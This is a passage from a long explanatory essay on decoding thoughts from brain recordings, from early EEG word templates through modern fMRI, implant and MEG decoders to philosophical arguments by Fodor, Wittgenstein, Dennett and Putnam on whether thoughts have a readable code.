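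Even the best scores don't show that the computer had recognised a thought, because the brain also responds to the sound of a heard word and the shape of a word on a screen. The EEG for "yes" might differ from the EEG for "second" because the words look different, whatever the person then says silently. The study included a small test with words that sound alike ("to", "too" and "two"; "here" and "hear"). The computer did slightly better than guessing, and Suppes and colleagues suggested that the brain was processing more than sound. But the participants had just seen these words, which are spelled differently.

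The results across people were more encouraging than Pinneo's. With one man's templates for heard words, the computer recognised 16 of another man's 35 samples, or 46%. With the men's roles reversed, it recognised 11. In 1998 the group extended the method to 12 spoken sentences. *Invariance between subjects of brain wave representations of language* (Suppes, Han and colleagues, 1999) reported tests on 19 people with sets of 24 or 48 sentences. So some of the response to language is common to different people, as expected when they hear the same sounds at the same moments. It is much less clear that they would share a pattern for a word that came to mind unprompted.

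A dictionary of useful size would also have taken a very long time to record. The first two participants heard a word about every 2.6 seconds. At that rate, 100 repetitions of each of 20,000 words would take

20,000 × 100 × 2.6 seconds ≈ 1,400 hours,

or two months without sleep. If the patterns changed from one day to the next, as they had in Pinneo's project, the first entries would be out of date long before the last.

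### Synthetic telepathy

The US Army returned to the idea in 2008 with a grant of about $4 million for research on "synthetic telepathy", led by the University of California, Irvine. The project aimed to recognise words that a soldier imagined saying and send them on by ordinary electronic means, so it was unrelated to the telepathy that Berger believed in.

The first experiments were far more modest. In *Toward EEG Sensing of Imagined Speech*, D'Zmura, Deng and colleagues (2009) asked people to imagine speaking one of two syllables in one of three rhythms. They found information about the task in several bands of the EEG, but some of that information could have been about the rhythm, which a person can keep without imagining any particular syllable. Discover's *Building a Telepathic Army* describes a related experiment by Gerwin Schalk, in which a hospital patient silently thought either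 "aah" or "ooh". Schalk worked with patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. These electrodes give much clearer signals than EEG, but distinguishing two vowels is still far short of reading a message.

### Words in blocks

A group at Karlsruhe in Germany tested the dictionary idea most thoroughly, starting with one of its own successes. Wester (2006) had apparently recognised unspoken words from EEG at a high rate. In a follow-up, *Further Investigations on Unspoken Speech*, Calliess (2006) got much better results when all the repetitions of a word were recorded in a row than in any other order he tried. He suspected that the computer was recognising when each recording was made.

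Porbadnigk, Wester and colleagues tried to settle the question in *Impact of Temporal Effects* (2009), using 68 recording sessions with 21 people. The words were "alpha", "bravo", "charlie", "delta" and "echo", each repeated 20 times in a session. A word appeared on a screen for two seconds. After a two-second pause, the participant blinked to mark the start, imagined saying the word without moving, and blinked again to mark the end. Sixteen electrodes recorded the EEG, most of them over the brain area that controls the face and mouth.

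The computer learned from 95 of the 100 recordings and was then tested on the other five, one of each word. Twenty rounds of this covered every recording once. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Most participants did three sessions with the words in different orders, without taking off the electrode cap in between.

| Order of the words | Average recognition |
|---|---|
| Blocks of 20, in alphabetical order | 45.95% |
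| Blocks of 20, in another order | 45.05% |
| Blocks of 5 | 22.10% |
| Random | 19.48% |
| Alpha, bravo, charlie, delta, echo, over and over | 18.09% |

With blocks of 20, the computer was right more than twice as often as it would have been by guessing, but with every other order its score was close to chance. This is probably because EEG recordings drift slowly for reasons unrelated to words, such as people getting tired or the contact between electrode and skin changing.

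Suppose that the signal contains nothing about the words but rises by one unit with each of the 100 recordings. If the blocks are in alphabetical order, the readings for "alpha" run from 1 to 20 and average 10.5, those for "bravo" run from 21 to 40 and average 30.5, and so on. A test recording with a reading of 27 is closest to the average for "bravo", which is the correct word. The computer would get every word right using only the time at which each recording was made. If the words come in random order, all five averages are near 50 and it does no better than chance. Real drift is less regular, which would explain a score of 45% instead of 100%.

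The computer's mistakes supported this explanation. It confused words most often when their blocks were next to each other, and less often the further apart the blocks were. This remained true when the researchers changed the order of the blocks. If similarities between the words had caused the confusions, the computer should have kept confusing the same words after the reordering.

Another plausible explanation was that participants thought each word more consistently when the words came in blocks, which they said helped them concentrate, and so gave the computer better examples. If so, blocks of five should have kept some of the advantage, but the score was only 22%. The researchers also trained the computer on blocks of 20 and tested it on the same person's recordings in other orders, where it performed at chance.

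That last test was inconclusive. With two people, the researchers trained the computer on one session of blocks and tested it on another, and the results were again at chance. Recordings from different sessions evidently differed too much for the method to work, whatever the order of the words, so the earlier failure did not show which explanation was right. A more direct test would have been a null-signal control, in which participants thought the same word throughout while the computer treated the session as five blocks of different words. Any success in telling the blocks apart could not then have come from the words.

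Porbadnigk and colleagues concluded that the original result was probably an artefact of the experiment's design. They added that they had tested only one method and had not shown that recognising unspoken words from EEG is impossible. Their finding doesn't explain Suppes's results, because he presented the words in random order. It may be relevant to Pinneo's, because he got higher scores with a fixed order than with a random one. Pinneo thought that people prepared better when they knew the next word. That is plausible, but a computer could also detect signs of a word's place in the list, such as a person relaxing after the last one. Recent systems that turn EEG into text raise a similar question.

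### From an active region to a thought

In the 1990s, researchers began using functional MRI to infer what people were doing mentally. If a brain region was active when people did a certain mental task, researchers often took activity there as a sign that someone was doing that kind of task. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this reverse inference and pointed out that it is not logically valid. Similarly, a wet street is some evidence of rain but does not prove it, because someone may have washed the street. Poldrack calculated how much evidence of a mental task an active brain region provides.

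His example was Broca's area, a region at the front of the brain, usually on the left, that people use in speaking. He searched a database of published comparisons between tasks. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Activity there was therefore

(166 ÷ 869) ÷ (199 ÷ 2,353) ≈ 2.26

times as common with language as without it.

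Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says how to use this number:

odds after the evidence = odds before × 2.26.

Suppose that before seeing the scan, a researcher thinks it equally likely that a task involves language or that it doesn't. Her odds are 1 to 1. If Broca's area is active, they become 2.26 to 1, so the probability of language is

2.26 ÷ (2.26 + 1) ≈ 69%.

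She has learned something, but she would still be wrong nearly a third of the time. If she had started with a probability of only 10%, activity in Broca's area would raise it to about 20%. If the area were not active, a probability of 50% would fall only to about 47%, because four-fifths of the language comparisons showed no activity there.

The database contained 365 comparisons in which Broca's area was active, and 199 of them, or 55%, did not involve language. That percentage depends on which experiments people had chosen to publish and on how the area and "language" are defined. A more selective region would provide stronger evidence. If a region were active in 19.1% of language comparisons but only 1% of others, activity there would raise the probability that the person was using language from 50% to 95%. The researcher would still know nothing about the words.

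Commercial lie detection by fMRI depended on a similar inference. In laboratory experiments, certain brain regions were on average more active when people lied, but some of these also become active when people concentrate or resolve a conflict. Andy's Brain Book's *Reverse Inference*, a guide for students, warns readers to check how often a region is active in general. Two American companies began selling fMRI lie detection tests in the 2000s, and one, Cephos, scanned Lorne Semrau, a Tennessee psychologist accused of health-care fraud. When one of his first two scans suggested that he was lying, the company attributed this to tiredness and scanned him again, with a more favourable result. In United States v. Semrau, a federal court refused to admit the evidence in 2010, and an appeals court agreed in 2012. Nobody knew how often the test was wrong outside the laboratory, and scientists in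 the field had not generally accepted it. The head of Cephos also testified that the scans could not show whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully.

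## Decoding as trained inference

Poldrack's calculation treated a brain region as either active or inactive. But even a small region contains dozens or hundreds of voxels, and their pattern can differ between two tasks when the total activity is the same. From about 2000, researchers trained computers to tell such patterns apart. They recorded people's responses to many faces and houses and had a computer work out what distinguished the two sets, without expecting the pattern for a face to look like a face.

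Decoding, the approach that replaced direct reading, depends on training a model on many pairs of stimulus and response. The word templates of Pinneo and Suppes were an early version, but a computer using templates can recognise only the items it has templates for. Later decoders avoided this limit by breaking each stimulus into features.

### From examples to a guess

Suppose researchers want to work out from fMRI which picture a person is looking at. They first show the person hundreds or thousands of pictures in the scanner and store each picture with the response that followed it.

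Next they turn every picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describes it. The features can be simple, such as the amount of vertical edge in each part of the picture. Today the features usually come from an artificial neural network trained on captioned photographs, which produces similar numbers for pictures with similar content.

The researchers then fit an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response from the features. In the commonest kind, each voxel has its own set of weights, and a computer adjusts them until the predictions come as close as possible to the recordings. With only two features, the result for one voxel might be

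response = 1 + 2 × wheels + 3 × fur,

where "wheels" and "fur" are 1 if the picture contains them and 0 if it doesn't. This model predicts a response of 3 to a bicycle and 4 to a dog. It also predicts a response of 6 to a dog riding a bicycle, even if the person has never seen such a thing in the scanner.

The last step is to work backwards from a new response. Say the voxel gives a reading of 5.5, and its readings typically miss the prediction by about 1 unit. If these errors follow the usual bell curve, the probability of a reading is proportional to

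exp(−(reading − prediction)² ÷ 2).

The prediction for the dog on the bicycle misses by 0.5 and the prediction for the dog alone by 1.5. The reading is therefore e^(1.125 − 0.125) ≈ 2.7 times as probable if the person is looking at the dog on the bicycle as it is if they are looking at the dog alone. This evidence is about as weak as activity in Broca's area is for language. But if ten voxels each supplied independent evidence of the same strength, the ratios would multiply to about 22,000 to 1. In practice the gain is smaller, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, but it is why decoders use thousands of voxels.

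Bayes' rule combines this evidence from the brain with the prior:

p(s|r) ∝ p(r|s) × p(s).

Here s is a possible stimulus and r is the recorded response. The encoding model gives p(r|s), the probability of that response if s was the stimulus. Multiplying this by the prior, p(s), gives a number proportional to p(s|r), the probability of the stimulus given the response. The decoder outputs the candidate stimulus with the highest p(s|r).

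### Bead or bread

The same rule works for words. Suppose a woman has thought of either "bead" or "bread", and her brain activity is three times as probable if the word was "bead". In the sentence so far, a language model rates "bread" as 100 times as likely. The odds in favour of "bread" are then

(1 ÷ 3) × 100 ≈ 33 to 1,

or a probability of about 97%, so the decoder prints "bread".

If the prior is accurate, printing "bread" is the best choice. A decoder without a prior would print "bead" and be wrong on 97% of such occasions. On the other 3%, the woman thought of a bead and her brain activity pointed to it, but the prior outweighed the evidence. She could get her word printed by thinking it repeatedly. Four independent recordings of the same strength would favour "bead" by 3⁴ = 81 to 1, which is not quite enough, and five would favour it by 243 to 1. More context would also help. After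 "she threaded a glass", a good language model would no longer assign "bread" the higher probability.

Many recent decoders predict the features directly from the response, without calculating this product, and pass them to a program that generates pictures or text. That program still has a prior, because it tends to produce pictures or text similar to its training data.

Decoding requires only the first of the four assumptions behind direct reading, that the signal carries the content, and this has to be true only in part. The responses to two stimuli must differ on average, but the difference can be small.

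The relation between stimulus and response also has to stay the same between training and use. It may change if the person is tired, imagines a picture instead of looking at it, or does not want to cooperate.

### From categories to sentences

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues showed six people pictures from eight categories, including faces, cats, houses and shoes. They divided each person's fMRI data into halves and tested whether a category's pattern in one half resembled its own pattern in the other half more than it resembled a different category's. It did in 96% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The score hardly fell when they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to that category. The weaker responses elsewhere also carried information, as one would expect of a distributed code.

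In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong applied the idea to a much finer feature, the angle of stripes. Cells in the visual cortex prefer edges at particular angles, but cells with the same preference form clusters far smaller than a voxel. Each voxel therefore contains cells of every preference, usually with slightly more of some than others. By combining many voxels, Kamitani and Tong could tell which of eight angles a set of stripes had. They then showed people two overlapping sets of stripes and asked them to attend to one. The picture was the same whichever set they attended to, but the decoder could identify the attended set, so it had inferred something about the person's state of mind.

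These decoders were still classifiers with a fixed list of answers. In 2008 Kendrick Kay and colleagues fitted an encoding model to predict two people's brain responses to 1,750 photographs from the position, angle and size of the edges in each one. The team then showed them 120 new photographs and, for each recording, chose the photograph whose predicted response matched it best. The choice was right 92% of the time for one person and 72% for the other, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

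Shinji Nishimoto and colleagues moved on to films in 2011. They trained their models on three people's brain responses to about two hours of film clips. To reconstruct a new clip, they predicted the responses to about 5,000 hours of YouTube video and averaged the 100 clips whose predicted responses best matched the measured ones. The results were blurred moving shapes, often with a recognisable person in the right place. The YouTube library acted as the prior, since the average could contain only what was in it.

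fMRI is slow compared with speech. People hear two or three words a second, but the blood response to each word lasts around ten seconds, so a single scan reflects 20 words or more. Earlier decoders that worked from outside the skull could typically identify only single words or short phrases, according to Physics World. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin worked around this slowness. A language model generated possible continuations of the text, an encoding model predicted the brain's response to each, and the computer kept those whose predicted responses best matched the recording.

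Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner to train the models. The decoder usually got the gist of a new story but rarely the exact words. When a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's license yet, the decoded text was "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The decoder also worked, though less well, when participants silently told themselves short stories they had rehearsed. From the decoded text, the researchers could always identify which of five stories a participant was telling.

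Tang and colleagues also asked participants to resist decoding by silently counting in sevens, naming animals or telling themselves a different story while a story played. Naming animals and telling another story made the decoded text much less accurate. A decoder trained on other people did little better than chance, so a person could also resist by refusing to lie still for the 16 hours of training.

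### Pictures that a person is looking at

Image decoders have improved most where researchers have the most data. *Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) used public fMRI recordings of volunteers who each looked at photographs for up to 40 hours. Its method sorts about 40,000 voxels from each brain into 128 clusters by what the voxels respond to. It then uses the clusters to predict two sets of features, one for the picture's content and one for its rough layout. An image generator starts from the layout and fills it in to match the content.

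The team also used an encoding model to predict how each volunteer's brain would respond to about 120,000 photographs that nobody had viewed in the scanner. They added these photographs, paired with the predicted responses, to the training data.

One test of Brain-IT checks whether its output is more like the photograph the person saw than like another one. With 40 hours of data per person, Brain-IT passed 96.4% of the time, against 93.0% for MindEye2, a well-known earlier decoder. With only one hour of data from a new person, Brain-IT scored 93.0% and MindEye2 scored 79.2%. One hour was enough because training on the new person's data only had to adjust the part of the model that describes individual voxels.

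A decoder that recovered only the category of a picture could score in this range. A stricter measure is the correlation between the pixels of the output and those of the photograph, which is 1 for a perfect copy. Brain-IT reached 0.386 with 40 hours of data and 0.331 with one hour, compared with 0.322 for MindEye2 with 40 hours. This is an improvement in colour and layout, but the output is still far from a copy. Beliy and colleagues also obtained recognisable pictures from 15 minutes of data. They acknowledge that the output sometimes gets both meaning and fine detail wrong, and they blame the unfaithful pictures of earlier methods on generators that can draw realistic images with little guidance from the brain.

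These analyses normally take hours or days. Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, produced pictures while the only participant, Iyer himself, was still in the scanner. They adapted a simplified MindEye2, trained on seven other people, using about one hour of his data. In a later session he saw a photograph every four seconds while keeping his eyes on a red dot, and pressed a button to report whether he had seen it before.

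A reconstruction took about 15 seconds from the moment the photograph appeared. More than half of that time went on waiting for the blood response to rise. Waiting longer improved the results, partly because the computer could better separate the response to one photograph from the responses to its neighbours. The team measured this by replaying the recordings afterwards as if they were arriving live:

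| When the analysis finished | Correct photograph chosen from 50 |
|---|---|
| After 15 seconds | 36% |
| After 36 seconds | 58% |
| After 2.7 minutes, on average | 66% |
| After a day, with full processing | 76% |

Guessing would be right 2% of the time. The fastest version scored 90.6% when choosing between only two photographs, so the same decoder can look mediocre or excellent depending on the number of alternatives. Averaging three viewings of each photograph raised the slowest version's score from 76% to 90%.

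In both studies, the content was something the person was seeing at the time. In *Reading Minds (Almost)*, a Princeton article about the real-time work, d'Oleire Uquillas notes that the system needs personal training data and does not reconstruct "arbitrary thoughts or memories". It also needs a person who will lie still and keep looking at the pictures, and it would fail if they closed their eyes.

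### Videos that a person remembers

Horikawa's mind captioning goes further by training a model on what people see and then using it to describe what they recall. Six volunteers each spent about 17 hours in the scanner, including nearly 12 hours watching the 2,108 short silent videos used for training. Other people wrote 20 captions for each video. A language model turned the captions into features, and Horikawa trained a linear model to predict those features from the volunteers' brain activity.

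The computer must then turn the resulting list of numbers into a sentence. It can't try every possible sentence, so it searches step by step, starting from a meaningless placeholder. A second language model suggests words to insert or substitute, and the computer keeps the versions whose features are closest to those predicted from the brain. After 100 rounds, the result is usually a sentence, such as a description of who is doing what and where.

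Horikawa scored each sentence by checking whether it matched the captions of the right video better than those of 99 others. For videos that people were watching, it did so about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The sentences also captured something about who did what to whom. Shuffling the words weakened the match to the right video, although the shuffled lists still identified many videos.

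For the recall test, volunteers learned to associate 72 videos with written descriptions. In the scanner they read a description, closed their eyes and replayed the video in their minds. Horikawa had trained the decoder only on brain activity recorded while volunteers watched videos, yet for the best volunteers it picked the recalled video out of 100 candidates nearly 40% of the time. It was considerably less accurate for the others. These scores came from brain activity averaged over five attempts at recalling each video, though Horikawa also got understandable descriptions from single attempts.

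Reading the description just beforehand cannot easily account for the result. The blood response is slow, so the reading could have affected the scans, but descriptions generated from the reading period itself were less accurate, and for most volunteers close to chance. The decoder also did not depend on silent speech. It worked almost as well when Horikawa left out the brain's language areas, and it produced English sentences although all the volunteers were native speakers of Japanese.

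This is good evidence that a decoder trained on perception can carry over to memory. However, the volunteers cooperated fully and recalled videos they had practised. Nobody tested whether the decoder could describe a daydream. Horikawa calls the method "an interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction", because the captions and language models help determine which descriptions it can produce.

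### Words that a person says silently

With implanted electrodes, researchers can decode silent speech much more directly than Pinneo could with EEG. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people whose speech was severely impaired or gone, three from ALS and one from a stroke. Surgeons had placed small grids of electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movements, including those of the lips and tongue.

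The researchers first compared brain activity as participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read seven short words. In the areas that control speech, each word produced a similar pattern in all four cases, but the pattern was weaker when the person only imagined saying the word. For one woman, a classifier recognised 97.9% of the words she tried to say and 72.6% of those she imagined saying; guessing would give about 14%.

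Three of the participants then read whole sentences on a screen and imagined saying them at their own pace, while a computer decoded them live. The decoder estimated the speech sounds from the neural activity, and a language model assembled them into words. The researchers trained the decoder on up to an hour of silent speech from each person, plus earlier recordings in which the person had tried to speak aloud.

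They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%. A reader could follow most sentences at 26%, but at 54% about every second word was wrong.

The decoded content lies somewhere between a thought and a motor plan. The participants were not moving their mouths, but they were deliberately imagining speech, and the signals came from areas that normally help produce it. Kunz and colleagues therefore also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce.

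In one test, a participant memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, her speech area carried information about the arrows, as if she were repeating "up, right, up" to herself. The information was missing when she had only one arrow to remember, and when she had to remember a drawing of lines that required similar movements. It became stronger when the researchers told her to memorise the arrows in words. In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted.

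The researchers also tested the decoder on free thought, asking participants to think about things such as a favourite quotation from a film. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Nobody could check the occasional plausible phrase against what the person had really thought, and the researchers decided not to publish any of it.

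Someone with an implant may still worry that the decoder will reveal private words, especially because a decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up some silent speech. The team found two ways to reduce this risk. Trying to speak produces an additional signal that imagining speech does not, so researchers can train a decoder for attempted speech to treat silent speech as silence, though the team tested this only on recordings. For people who want to use silent speech, the decoder can stay locked until they think of a chosen keyword. In live tests with one participant, the decoder correctly detected whether she had thought of the keyword 98.75% of the time.

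### Sentences that a person types

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes typing without surgery. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted chips* (Dolan, 2026) describes the version published in Nature Neuroscience. Thirty-five skilled typists in Spain took part in sessions of about an hour each. Twenty wore EEG caps and 20 sat in an MEG scanner, with five doing both. The researchers excluded one MEG recording because of metal interference.

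Participants read a short Spanish sentence one word at a time, waited a second and a half, and typed it from memory. They could not see what they were typing or correct it. For each keystroke, the computer received brain data from 0.2 seconds before the key went down to 0.3 seconds after.

The researchers measured the character error rate, which is the number of single-letter changes needed to correct the output divided by the number of letters in the sentence. Printing "bead" for "bread" is one error in five letters, or 20%. With MEG, the error rate averaged 29% and was 18% for the best participant. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported error rates of 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. The EEG output was rarely readable.

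The system works in three stages. One neural network makes a first guess at each key, and a second revises the guesses using the rest of the sentence. A language model based on Spanish Wikipedia then scores how well each letter follows the ones before it. The final choice depends on

log(probability from the brain data) + 5 × (score from the language model).

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this is a weighted variant of Bayes' rule. Lévy and colleagues chose the weight of 5 by trying different values.

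The language model sometimes corrected the typist's errors. One participant meant to write "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks) but typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", and the decoder printed the sentence correctly. As with bread and bead, the prior improved the output by moving it away from what was typed and towards what people usually write, which in this case was also what the typist had intended.

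Most of the information from the brain seems to concern finger movements. When the decoder chose a wrong letter, it was usually one close to the right letter on the keyboard, which would be unexpected if it were picking up sounds or meanings. Inside the first network, the letters also fell into two groups that matched the left and right hands exactly. Brain2Qwerty is therefore mostly decoding a motor plan as the person carries it out.

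Some letters might have been predictable from the rhythm of typing, since each piece of data was aligned with a keystroke. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG data with artificial signals that kept the alignment. Accuracy, with rare and common letters weighted equally, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 3.45% expected by chance.

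A second version followed in June 2026. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total. Unlike the first version, this one can detect when a key was pressed, and it can decode sentences in real time. It got 39% of words wrong on average. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) gives an accuracy of 78% for the best participant, for whom more than half of the sentences had at most one wrong word. It also reports that other methods that need no surgery got 8% of words right. These figures are not comparable with the 29% for letters in the first version, because they count whole words, and a single wrong letter makes a word wrong.

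*Text Without Typing* describes the new version, which ends with a large language model that corrects the decoded words. Despite the title, the participants were typing. The article also reports that the first stage got about 50% of letters wrong with 20 hours of training data and about 25% wrong with all 90. The error rate fell by 11 or 12 percentage points each time the data doubled, with no sign yet of levelling off. It must level off eventually, because at that rate a little over two more doublings would bring it to zero.

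Electrodes in the brain still do far better. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) decoded the finger movements that two paralysed people attempted on an imaginary keyboard, also with help from a language model. According to Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Paralyzed People*, one participant reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%, and calibrating the system took as few as 30 sentences.

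The comparison also favours the implants because their users could not type with their own hands, while everyone in the MEG studies could. Lévy and colleagues note that their training method requires knowing which key a person pressed and when, so it would not work for someone who is completely paralysed. They suggest having people imagine typing instead, or building a decoder that needs no training data from a new user.

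## Whether thoughts have a code that a reader could learn

A decoder learns which recordings go with which labels. Someone who learns a few thousand words of a language and some rules of its grammar can also understand sentences that nobody has written before. If the brain encoded thoughts in such a language, researchers could in principle learn it and then read thoughts for which they had no examples. Views of mind reading differ first on whether the brain has such a language. Some philosophers think it must, and others doubt that it has anything a reader could translate.

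Suppose a woman looks at a glass and believes there is water in it. The views differ on what a reader could find in her brain.

### A language of thought

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known case for an inner language in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that thinking is a kind of computation and that a computation needs symbols to work on. Infants and animals solve problems without being able to speak, so the symbols can't be words of English. Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn added the second premise below in 1988:

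1. A person can think any number of new thoughts, although her brain is finite.
2. Anyone who can think that the water is in the glass can also think that the glass is in the water.
3. The best explanation is that the brain builds thoughts from reusable parts according to rules, as people build sentences.
4. Therefore the brain has an inner language, with symbols for things such as water and glasses.

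On this view, the woman's belief has a symbol for water in one position and a symbol for the glass in another. A reader who had learned these symbols from her beliefs about water in jugs and wine in glasses could read this belief without having seen an example of it.

The second premise is hard to explain if every thought has its own unrelated brain state. But even if the brain builds thoughts from parts according to rules, a researcher may not be able to identify the parts. Fodor himself held that one psychological state can take many physical forms. Two people could share an inner language and have no physical pattern in common, just as two computers can store the same text, one on a magnetic disk and the other in a chip. Artificial networks also handle new combinations of words while using distributed codes, in which no single unit stands for a word.

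### A seed with no plan of the plant

Ludwig Wittgenstein had already questioned whether the brain need contain anything that corresponds to a thought. He did so in remarks that he dictated in late autumn 1947, by the dating of Klagge, in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*, and that his editors later included in *Zettel*. He found it entirely natural to suppose that nothing happening in the brain is "correlated with associating or with thinking". He accepted that impulses from the brain go with speech. But he asked why the order in what people say should have to come from a matching order further in. He argued by analogy:

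1. One can imagine a plant whose seeds always grow into plants of the same kind, although nothing in a seed corresponds to the plant.
2. A botanist could then predict the plant only from the seed's history, and not by examining the seed.
3. Thoughts might be related to the brain in the same way.
4. Therefore it might be impossible to read thoughts off the brain.

In the example, the woman's belief might consist in her having filled the glass at the tap and being ready to drink from it. Nothing in her brain at that moment would have to correspond to "water". *No intentions in the brain*, a Wittgensteinian paper from 2019, similarly treats intentions as patterns that extend over space and time.

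This argument establishes only a possibility, and real seeds turned out to be different. Their DNA varies between species, and a biologist can use the difference to identify them. Some kinds of thinking can also be identified from physical differences. Decoders can pick out which video a person is replaying in her mind or which word she is saying silently, so something in the brain does correlate with these.

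A defender of Wittgenstein could answer that such results concern events lasting a few seconds. A person can believe for years that water is wet without anything happening in her mind that a scanner could detect. Wittgenstein's point about history also still partly holds, since a biologist can learn little from a DNA sequence unless someone has already connected similar sequences with living plants.

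### What it would take to find sentences in a head

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett suspected that the idea of an inner script made no sense, though he found it tempting. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), he imagined an art critic called Sam who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may think they are good, or he may know they are bad and praise them out of loyalty. If he would never admit that they are bad, he behaves the same way in both cases, and it seems natural to look for the answer in his brain. If there were such a script, a scientist could use the beliefs Sam admits to as a Rosetta Stone, and then read the ones he hides.

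The plan closely resembles modern decoding. Dennett set six conditions for calling what the scientist found "brain writing". Applied to the woman and her glass, they are:

- The writing has a grammar, so that a reader who knows it can work out sentences she has not seen before.
- The symbols for "water" and "wine" differ physically.
- An instrument can detect the difference.
- The translated sentences fit what the woman says and does. If they say that the glass is empty while she is drinking from it, the translation is wrong.
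- Her brain uses the writing, so that it helps to make her reach for the glass when she is thirsty.
- The sentences are mostly consistent with each other.

The fifth condition is easy to overlook. Dennett mentions locust nerve signals that accurately encode wing position. When experimenters replaced these signals with random ones, the locusts flew just as well. An animal may therefore not use the information that a scientist can read from its nervous system.

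His main argument against storing beliefs as sentences concerns their number:

1. If beliefs are sentences in the brain, every belief needs its own sentence.
2. People have endlessly many beliefs, such as that water is not a metal and that a glass of it weighs less than an elephant.
3. A finite brain can store only some of these sentences and must work out the others when it needs them.
4. Working them out takes further knowledge. If that knowledge also consists of sentences, the brain needs still more knowledge to use them, and so on without end.
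5. Therefore the brain must hold some of its knowledge in a form other than sentences.

The second premise is less of an exaggeration than it sounds. Someone who knows 20,000 kinds of thing can say of almost any two that they are different. That alone gives

20,000 × 19,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 200 million

beliefs. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. The woman's belief that her glass does not contain sand may therefore not exist as a sentence anywhere until someone asks her.

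Dennett also considered what would happen if a scientist could write beliefs into the brain as well as read them. Suppose the scientist rewires the brain of a man called Tom to try to make him believe that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may realise that he has no brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother. Either way, he has not acquired the belief. To give him that one belief, the scientist would have to give him many others that fit it. Similarly, someone who thinks there is water in a glass, but does not expect it to be wet or to spill when the glass tips over, hardly has a belief about water.

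Dennett was more hopeful about judgments, single thoughts that come to mind in words. They occur one at a time and have a definite wording, so a finite mechanism with a grammar could represent any of them. Decoders of silent speech work with something close to these judgments. But a judgment is only evidence of a belief. Sam's last thought might be that he fathered a great artist, and he might be deceiving himself. A sentence can also stick in the mind without being a belief. Dennett remembered from a Chekhov play that Balzac was married in Berditchev, but did not count this as one of his beliefs.

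He admitted he had no proof that brain writing is impossible. His argument about numbers rules out a brain that stores everything as sentences, but not one that stores some things that way.

### Water on two planets

Dennett's paper appeared in *Language, mind, and knowledge*, a volume edited by Gunderson (1975), alongside Putnam's (1975) *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Putnam's argument would apply even if the brain contained perfectly legible sentences. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its seas and taps has a very complicated formula, which he shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. This liquid looks and tastes like water, and the people there call it "water".

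1. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. An Earth man called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts, feelings and inner speech.
2. Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O, and his double's word referred to XYZ.
3. Therefore what is in a speaker's head does not settle what his words refer to.

One objection is that human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not have been exact duplicates. Putnam's other example avoids this problem. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he had the same idea of both. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because some speakers of his language could tell the trees apart. Other philosophers soon extended the argument from words to beliefs.

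*Thoughts on Twin Earth*, a reply to Putnam, argues that meanings are still in the head in several senses. That seems right for much of what a mind reader would want to know. Both Oscars expect the liquid to quench their thirst, and Putnam's argument doesn't rule out detecting that expectation with a scan.

A perfect reading of the woman's brain could thus show that she takes the glass to contain the clear, drinkable liquid that comes out of taps, but not which chemical that liquid is. This hardly matters for most purposes. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam wrote that he would translate a Twin Earth remark about a glass of water word for word and add a footnote about XYZ only in some cases.

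A reader who looks only at the brain misses more when a thought concerns a particular person. Two women in different towns might both think "my sister is late", with the same irritation and the same vague picture of a woman hurrying. However similar their brains were, a reader would still have to know their families to tell which sister each had in mind.

### Meaning from the labels

A trained decoder avoids much of this because it gets its meanings from the labels. If the woman's brain reliably responds differently to water and to sand, a model can learn to print "water" without finding an inner sentence. The researchers also live on her planet, so their word refers to the same liquid as hers.

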